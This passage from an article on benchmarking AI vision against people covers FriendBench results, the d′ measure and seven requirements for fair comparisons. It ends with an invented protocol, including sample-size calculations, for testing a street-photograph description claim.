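| Best model | 56.2% | 66.7% | 66.7% |

The difference between the best model and the majority vote was not statistically significant in any column. With only 96 clips, this is weak evidence that they are equal. The 95% interval for the best model's video score runs from 57% to 75%, which includes the scores of both the average person and the majority vote.

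Choosing the best model after seeing the results also makes the models look better than they are. If nine models guessed independently on 96 clips, we would expect the best to score about 58%. The best of the nine models that read the transcripts scored 56.2%, so its lead over people is probably due to chance.

Seeing the pairs as well as hearing them raised people's accuracy by about 4.5 points, but the top model score stayed at 66.7%. Google's Gemini Pro, the best model with sound alone, fell to 57.3% with video, while the smaller Gemini Flash rose from 63.5% to 66.7%. Girard and colleagues conclude that the strongest models make too little use of visible behaviour.

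The best video model recognised 91.7% of the strangers but only 41.7% of the pairs who knew each other. The majority vote was right about 74.5% and 70.2% of them. The model was much readier to answer "strangers". To separate this habit from the ability to tell the pairs apart, the team used a measure called d′ (d-prime):

d′ = z(*H*) − z(*F*).

*H* is the share of familiar pairs the observer calls familiar, *F* is the share of strangers the observer calls familiar, and z converts a share into a position on the bell curve. The model's d′ was 1.12 and the majority vote's was 1.16, so they were almost equally good at telling familiar pairs from strangers. Under the method's usual assumptions, an observer with no preference for either answer would be right Φ(d′/2) of the time, where Φ converts the position back into a share. For the model this is about 71%, almost the same as the majority's 71.9%.

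The model's accuracy is a little misleading, because part of its shortfall comes from a bias that a different threshold could correct. But anyone relying on its answers as they are would miss more than half of the pairs who knew each other.

### Seven requirements

These arguments and the earlier cases lead to seven requirements for a test of superhuman vision. None of them is free.

1. The testers should state which population of pictures the claim covers and draw a random sample from it. Otherwise the score depends on whoever chose the pictures. The main cost is access, since many relevant pictures, such as those from security cameras, are private. Most of a random sample may also be easy, so it has to be large.
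2. They should report probing pictures separately, and choose them before anyone has seen the tested model's answers. A random sample can miss rare failures. If a model fails on a type of scene that makes up one picture in 1,000, a sample of 1,500 has a 22% chance of containing none. Selecting the pictures afterwards would guarantee a bad score, as with ResNet-50 on ImageNet-A. The price of choosing in advance is that some of the pictures will turn out to be easy.
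3. They should describe the people by number, training, time and motivation, because a human baseline depends heavily on all of these. Good human data are slow to collect, and Shankar and colleagues needed two months just to train five people on ImageNet's labels.
4. Both sides should get the same resolution, viewing time, tools and number of attempts, because an advantage in any of these can look like better vision. Exact matching can create conditions that nobody meets in practice, so the testers may have to run the test a second time under ordinary conditions.
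5. They should publish results for subgroups and for individual pictures. An average hid the errors on darker-skinned women in gender classification, and only picture-by-picture results can reveal whether people and models fail on the same pictures. Reliable results for small groups require many more pictures.
6. The pictures should be private or new, so that the model can't have learned the answers. Outsiders then can't check the answer key. The testers can publish everything after the test, but must collect new pictures for the next one. If the model runs on its developer's computers, the pictures stop being private as soon as the testers send them.
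7. The claim should be no wider than the sample. A result for one country's road signs says little about another's. This makes individual results less impressive, and a broad claim takes many tests.

The fifth requirement conflicts with the sixth, because publishing a picture spoils it for later tests. Releasing half of the pictures would be a reasonable compromise. Critics could check that half for faulty labels and shortcuts, and the other half would stay usable for a while.

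FriendBench meets several of these requirements. The people and models received nearly the same instructions, and the team published the clips, the human ratings and the models' answers. But all the human raters lived in the United States, and the pairs were recorded in a studio, so we can't infer from the result how well a model or a person would judge strangers in a café.

### Choices that depend on the claim

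Testers still have to decide which people a machine should beat. The best face-recognition algorithm in the study by Phillips and colleagues beat students but only equalled trained examiners, so "better than people" would have overstated the result. Experts are the right comparison for a system meant to replace or advise them, but an average person is fairer if the system will do something that untrained people now do. Testers also have to choose between comparing the machine with one person and with a group. In FriendBench, the best video model beat the average person by six points but lost to the majority vote by five.

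The time people get to look at each image should suit both the model and the claim being tested. A brief glance was a fair match for the single-pass networks of 2018 to 2021, but it is a much less fair match for current multimodal models, which can write out long chains of reasoning and enlarge parts of a picture. For a practical claim, the time limit should match the job, such as a few seconds for a driver or several minutes for someone who checks insurance photographs. If the claim isn't about a particular job, testers could report results for several time limits, as Mayo and colleagues did.

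The hardest choice is whether to include pictures that favour machines, such as those of dog breeds or rare snakes. Leaving them out would hide a real strength, but adding many of them could produce almost any result. If the claim is about a specific population of pictures, testers can sample from it at random, so that these pictures appear as often as they do in that population. Vision in general has no natural population to sample from, so the best testers can do is report results for each kind of picture separately instead of combining them into one score.

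### A protocol for one claim

Suppose a company claims that its model is better than people at describing street photographs, and an independent team wants to test this. The plan below is an invented example of what the requirements would mean in practice.

The team first narrows the claim to photographs of public streets in 20 named cities during one month. It picks places and times at random, including times at night, and sends photographers to take one picture at each place in a random direction. Pictures from the web would be cheaper, but people mostly post pictures with a clear subject.

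The test also needs a standard for a good description. Each photographer writes a short checklist of what matters in the scene, such as a blocked pavement or a person waving, and a colleague checks that everything on it is visible in the photograph. A description passes if it has at most 60 words, mentions everything on the checklist and contains no false statement. Without the checklist, "a street with some buildings" would nearly always pass. As a blind control, the model also writes descriptions without seeing the photographs, and almost all of these should fail.

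The number of photographs depends on the smallest difference that the team wants to detect. Suppose 97% of the model's descriptions would pass and 95% of people's. The team wants an 80% chance of detecting this difference, and no more than a 5% chance of reporting a difference if there is none. If the model and the people describe different photographs, each side needs

*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

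photographs. With *p*₁ = 0.97 and *p*₂ = 0.95, this is 7.85 × 0.0766 / 0.0004, or about 1,500 for each side and 3,000 in all.

If both sides describe the same photographs, the team needs to collect only half as many. It may need fewer still, because photographs on which both pass or both fail no longer affect the comparison. Let *D* be the share of photographs on which exactly one side passes, and *δ* the difference in accuracy, here 0.02. The number of photographs is then about

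*n* = (1.96√*D* + 0.84√(*D* − *δ*²))² / *δ*².

This number depends on how often the model and a person fail on the same images, as the table shows. The third column gives error consistency, measured by kappa.

| Both fail | Exactly one fails (*D*) | Kappa | Photographs needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15% (unrelated errors) | 7.7% | 0 | 1,510 |
| 1% | 6% | 0.22 | 1,175 |
| 2% | 4% | 0.48 | 780 |
| 3% (person also fails wherever the model does) | 2% | 0.74 | 390 |

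Earlier studies found that people and models often fail on different pictures, so the team shouldn't count on needing far fewer photographs. It plans to have people and models describe the same 1,500 photographs.

Sixty adults from the 20 cities each describe 75 photographs, so that three people describe each one. They have four minutes per photograph and can zoom in. The team pays them by the hour, with a bonus for descriptions that pass. The test needs this many people because their skill will vary. If their true accuracies typically vary by three points around the average, the average of 60 people is uncertain by about 0.4 points. With five people, the uncertainty would be 1.3 points, too much when the expected difference is only two points. A separate group of ten professionals who describe pictures for blind people does the same task.

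The company fixes the version of the model before the test. The model gets the same image files, instructions and four minutes as the human participants, and can enlarge parts of a photograph. Neither side can search the web. The model describes every photograph three times, and the team scores each description separately instead of keeping the best.

Two judges check every description against the photograph and the checklist, and a third settles disagreements. The judges see each description as a list of single statements, so that its style doesn't reveal who wrote it. If they wrongly failed 2% of good descriptions on both sides, the number needed per side in the design with separate photographs would rise from 1,500 to about 2,270. The extra descriptions of each photograph give the team some margin for such errors.

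At two minutes per judgement, the main test takes about 600 hours of judging and 300 hours of describing, not counting photography, the professionals' work or settling disagreements.

Before the model runs, a second team collects 300 probing photographs, such as a life-size person in a bus advertisement, a reflection in a shop window or a car on its roof. People and the model describe these too, but the results don't count towards the main score. If the model passes 80% of them, the margin of error is about 4.5 percentage points.

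The team also reports results by city, weather and time of day. If 300 of the main photographs show streets at night, an accuracy of 95% on them has a margin of error of about 2.5 points. That many photographs is enough to reveal a serious weakness at night but not to confirm a two-point lead.

Finally, the team publishes its rule for success before collecting any descriptions. The claim passes if the whole 95% interval for the model's lead is above zero. The calculation has to treat both the photographs and the people as samples, as Girard and colleagues did when they analyzed the human ratings.

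If the model succeeds, the team can say that this version correctly described street photographs from these 20 cities, in that month, more often than untrained adults who had four minutes per photograph. The team can't extend that claim to the professionals unless the model beats them too. If people did better on the probing photographs, the announcement should say so alongside the main result.
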